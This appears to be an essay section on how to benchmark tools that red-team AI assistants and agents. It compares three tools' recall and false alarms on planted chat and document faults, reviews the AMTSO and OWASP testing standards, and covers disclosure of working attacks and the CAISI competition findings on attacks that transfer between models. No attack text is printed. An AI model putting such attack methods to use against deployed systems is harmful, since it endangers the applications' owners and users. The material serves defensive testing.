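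The online shop worries mostly about what strangers type into its chat window and has nobody to configure a tool. It should choose Alder, which finds 60% of the chat faults at its default settings and rarely raises a false alarm.

A marketplace whose assistant reads thousands of sellers' reviews should choose Cedar. With the makers' settings, Cedar finds 40 of the document faults and Birch finds 32. With only 80 scenarios, that gap could easily be due to chance, but Birch also flags 40 sound twins, while Cedar flags only eight. Ranking the tools by total planted faults found with these settings would put Cedar last, even though it is the best choice for this marketplace.

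Many buyers face both kinds of attack. If *w* is the share of a buyer's likely faults that attackers can reach through chat, Alder's expected recall at default settings is 0.60*w* + 0.10(1 − *w*) and Cedar's is 0.15*w* + 0.35(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is about 0.36, so Alder is better for a buyer who expects more than about 36% of the faults to be reachable through chat.

A bank with its own security team might prefer Birch. If one in ten of the bank's releases had a fault like the planted ones, 1,000 releases would include 100 faulty ones. With the maker's settings, Birch would catch 55 of these and wrongly flag 225 of the 900 sound releases, while Alder would catch about 38 and wrongly flag about 34. Choosing Birch would therefore mean checking about 11 more false alarms for each extra fault caught, which is reasonable if a missed leak costs far more than 11 checks. A better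 judge might improve Birch further. In the test, Birch broke 100 of the faulty applications, but its judge missed 12 of those successes.

The makers' versions rank in the same order on past failures as on the planted faults. This is some evidence that the planted faults were realistic, but with 40 past failures, each percentage has a margin of error of about 15 points.

The tests on the live applications instead measure how much a second tool adds. The testers ran the makers' versions and also hired people to attack the same four applications.

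| | Confirmed flaws | Found by no other tool |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 2 |
| Birch | 14 | 5 |
| Cedar | 8 | 6 |

A company that already has Birch would find six more flaws by adding Cedar but only two more by adding Alder, even though Alder found more flaws than Cedar overall. The three tools together found 22 flaws. The people found 18, including six that every tool missed, which brings the known total to 28. Birch found half of these, so its recall is at most 50%, and any undiscovered flaws would lower it.

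The testers publish the results separately, without an overall score. Their report includes the versions, settings, funding sources and the result of every run, so that buyers with different priorities can work out which tool suits them.

### How the design compares with existing proposals

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues proposed that regulators set a minimum accuracy for a tool's judge. A tool whose judge fell below the minimum for some type of vulnerability would not qualify to test for that type. They also proposed that developers upload their tools to a shared platform with tests that keep changing. The minimum would have exposed many of the faulty judges described earlier, but accuracy is the wrong measure. If only 5% of attacks succeed, a judge that always reports failure is 95% accurate. A better rule would set separate limits for missed successes and false alarms. Such a rule could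 only be a first requirement, because a tool with a perfect judge may still be bad at attacking.

GreyZone comes closest to the shared platform. Zhou and colleagues have set up a public leaderboard, anyone can write an adapter for another tool, and no company funded the work. To serve as the test described here, GreyZone would need a working attack for each scenario and sound twins. It would also need some private cases, because makers can currently practise on all 46 scenarios before they submit a result.

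The foundation behind the OWASP Benchmark has also published a guide for buyers, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*. Now at version 1.0, it covers both simple chatbots and agents that can take actions. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide recommends looking for reproducible tests over several messages, human checks of serious findings, and logs that allow an exact replay. It warns against vendors that pass off stock attack libraries as their own work or promise complete coverage with one click. Buyers can use these criteria to draw up a shortlist, but they don't measure how many faults a tool finds. A vendor could meet most of them with a well-run tool that has weak attacks.

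AMTSO's rules are most useful for fairness. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) shows that version 1.3 of the standard is in use. The test covered eight products, but only two makers, Avast and Avira, chose to participate formally, which brings rights such as commenting on the results. The tester announced its plan on 20 May and began on 26 May. The 2019 text required five business days' notice, not counting Fridays, so the newer version may have relaxed that rule. AMTSO reviews the standard every six months and accepts suggestions from anyone.

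Makers have less control over whether they take part under the 2019 text than they had in NIST's expositions, where they could withdraw in secret. Unless the test plan lets makers opt out, the tester may include a product against its maker's wishes. The published results must state who funded the test, how the tester obtained the products and which conflicts of interest exist. Makers of red-teaming tools would also have to waive any licence terms that forbid publication.

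The AMTSO standard has gaps that a new test should close. Testers may charge makers to dispute a result, which favours rich companies, so disputes here would be free. If a tester never publishes a test, AMTSO removes the plan from its website, so a sponsor could suppress a bad result and leave no public record of the test. The plan for a red-teaming test should stay public even if the results are never published. AMTSO also states that compliance doesn't assure accurate results. Makers have a strong influence on the rules, too. Of the 15 working-group members listed in the 2019 text, ten worked for companies that sell security products and two for test laboratories.

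### Keeping the test from wearing out

Makers will tune their tools to any test that affects sales, and public cases make this easy. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for AI models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The company also runs public competitions to collect new attacks. A test of tools could likewise keep its faults private and add new ones, for example by replacing 40 of the 160 in each round and publishing the retired ones. Outsiders could then check the quality of past cases without seeing the current ones.

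The remaining 120 faults are reused in the next round so that results can be compared between rounds. The retired faults, once published, can help show whether a tool has been tuned to them. If one tool finds 60% of the published faults but only 35% of comparable new ones, while each of its rivals does equally well on both sets, its maker has probably tuned it to the published faults.

Tools that run on their maker's servers are harder to deal with because they receive a description of the target and all the target's replies, so the maker could learn the private cases during the first run. The testers can ask for a copy that runs on their own machines. If the maker refuses, they can run the tool last and retire the cases used in that run, but retiring cases soon becomes expensive.

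### Publishing without helping attackers

Full logs let others check the results, but they could also give attackers working methods. A missing permission check that exists only in a test copy endangers nobody, so the testers can publish those results as soon as they have removed any attack text that would also work elsewhere. They report flaws in the live applications first to the owners, who get a fixed period, such as 90 days, to repair them.

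If a tool breaks an assistant built on a robust model, the testers should warn the developers of other models as well as the owner, because the same attack may work on those models too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped to analyse a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which broke the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

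During the waiting period, the testers can publish the number of findings and a digital fingerprint of the sealed logs. Anyone who later receives the logs can recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the testers have changed anything. Some attack texts may be too dangerous to publish even after the waiting period, but independent reviewers could inspect those in private.

### Human testers as a baseline

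Tool makers sometimes compare their products with people, and the results depend heavily on who those people are and the conditions they work under. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the developers' own tool found almost four times as many vulnerabilities as human experts with the same number of queries. An equal query limit suits software and doesn't account for the advantage people have in being able to think for an hour between messages.

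Large competitions give a very different impression of human ability. In the one CAISI analysed, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and broke all 13 models at least once. The models still differed sharply in how often they failed, so the results could be used to compare them. The attackers averaged roughly 600 attempts each, far more than most companies could pay experts to make.

Most participants in a red-teaming competition achieve much less than the whole group. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, but only 1,179 people (about 26%) broke at least one model. Beating one randomly chosen participant is therefore very weak evidence of a tool's ability, while few tools could match the combined efforts of thousands.

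A useful baseline would be several experienced people attacking the same targets as the tools, with limits on both hours and messages. The researchers should publish each person's results separately. They should also have the same people attack a different set of applications with the help of a tool, since most buyers with a security team will want to know how much the tool would help that team.

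### When one example is enough

Some security specialists will object that red teaming was never meant to produce percentages. Its traditional purpose was to find out how a system can fail, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* acknowledges, and that is still the right goal for many decisions. One leaked address is reason enough for the shop to delay a release, and a tool that fails 99 times before it finds a serious new flaw has served its purpose.

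When a tool finds nothing, there are no examples to examine, and the shop can judge how far to trust the clean report only from the tool's recall. Examples are also a poor guide to which tool to buy, since every maker can show a few impressive ones.

A company that can't wait for a public test can roughly estimate a tool's recall by planting ten varied faults in a copy of its own assistant. If the tool finds none of them, its recall for such faults is probably below 26%, and if it finds all ten, its recall is probably above 74%. Any result in between leaves a wide range of plausible values, but the exercise takes days instead of months and uses the application the company wants to protect.
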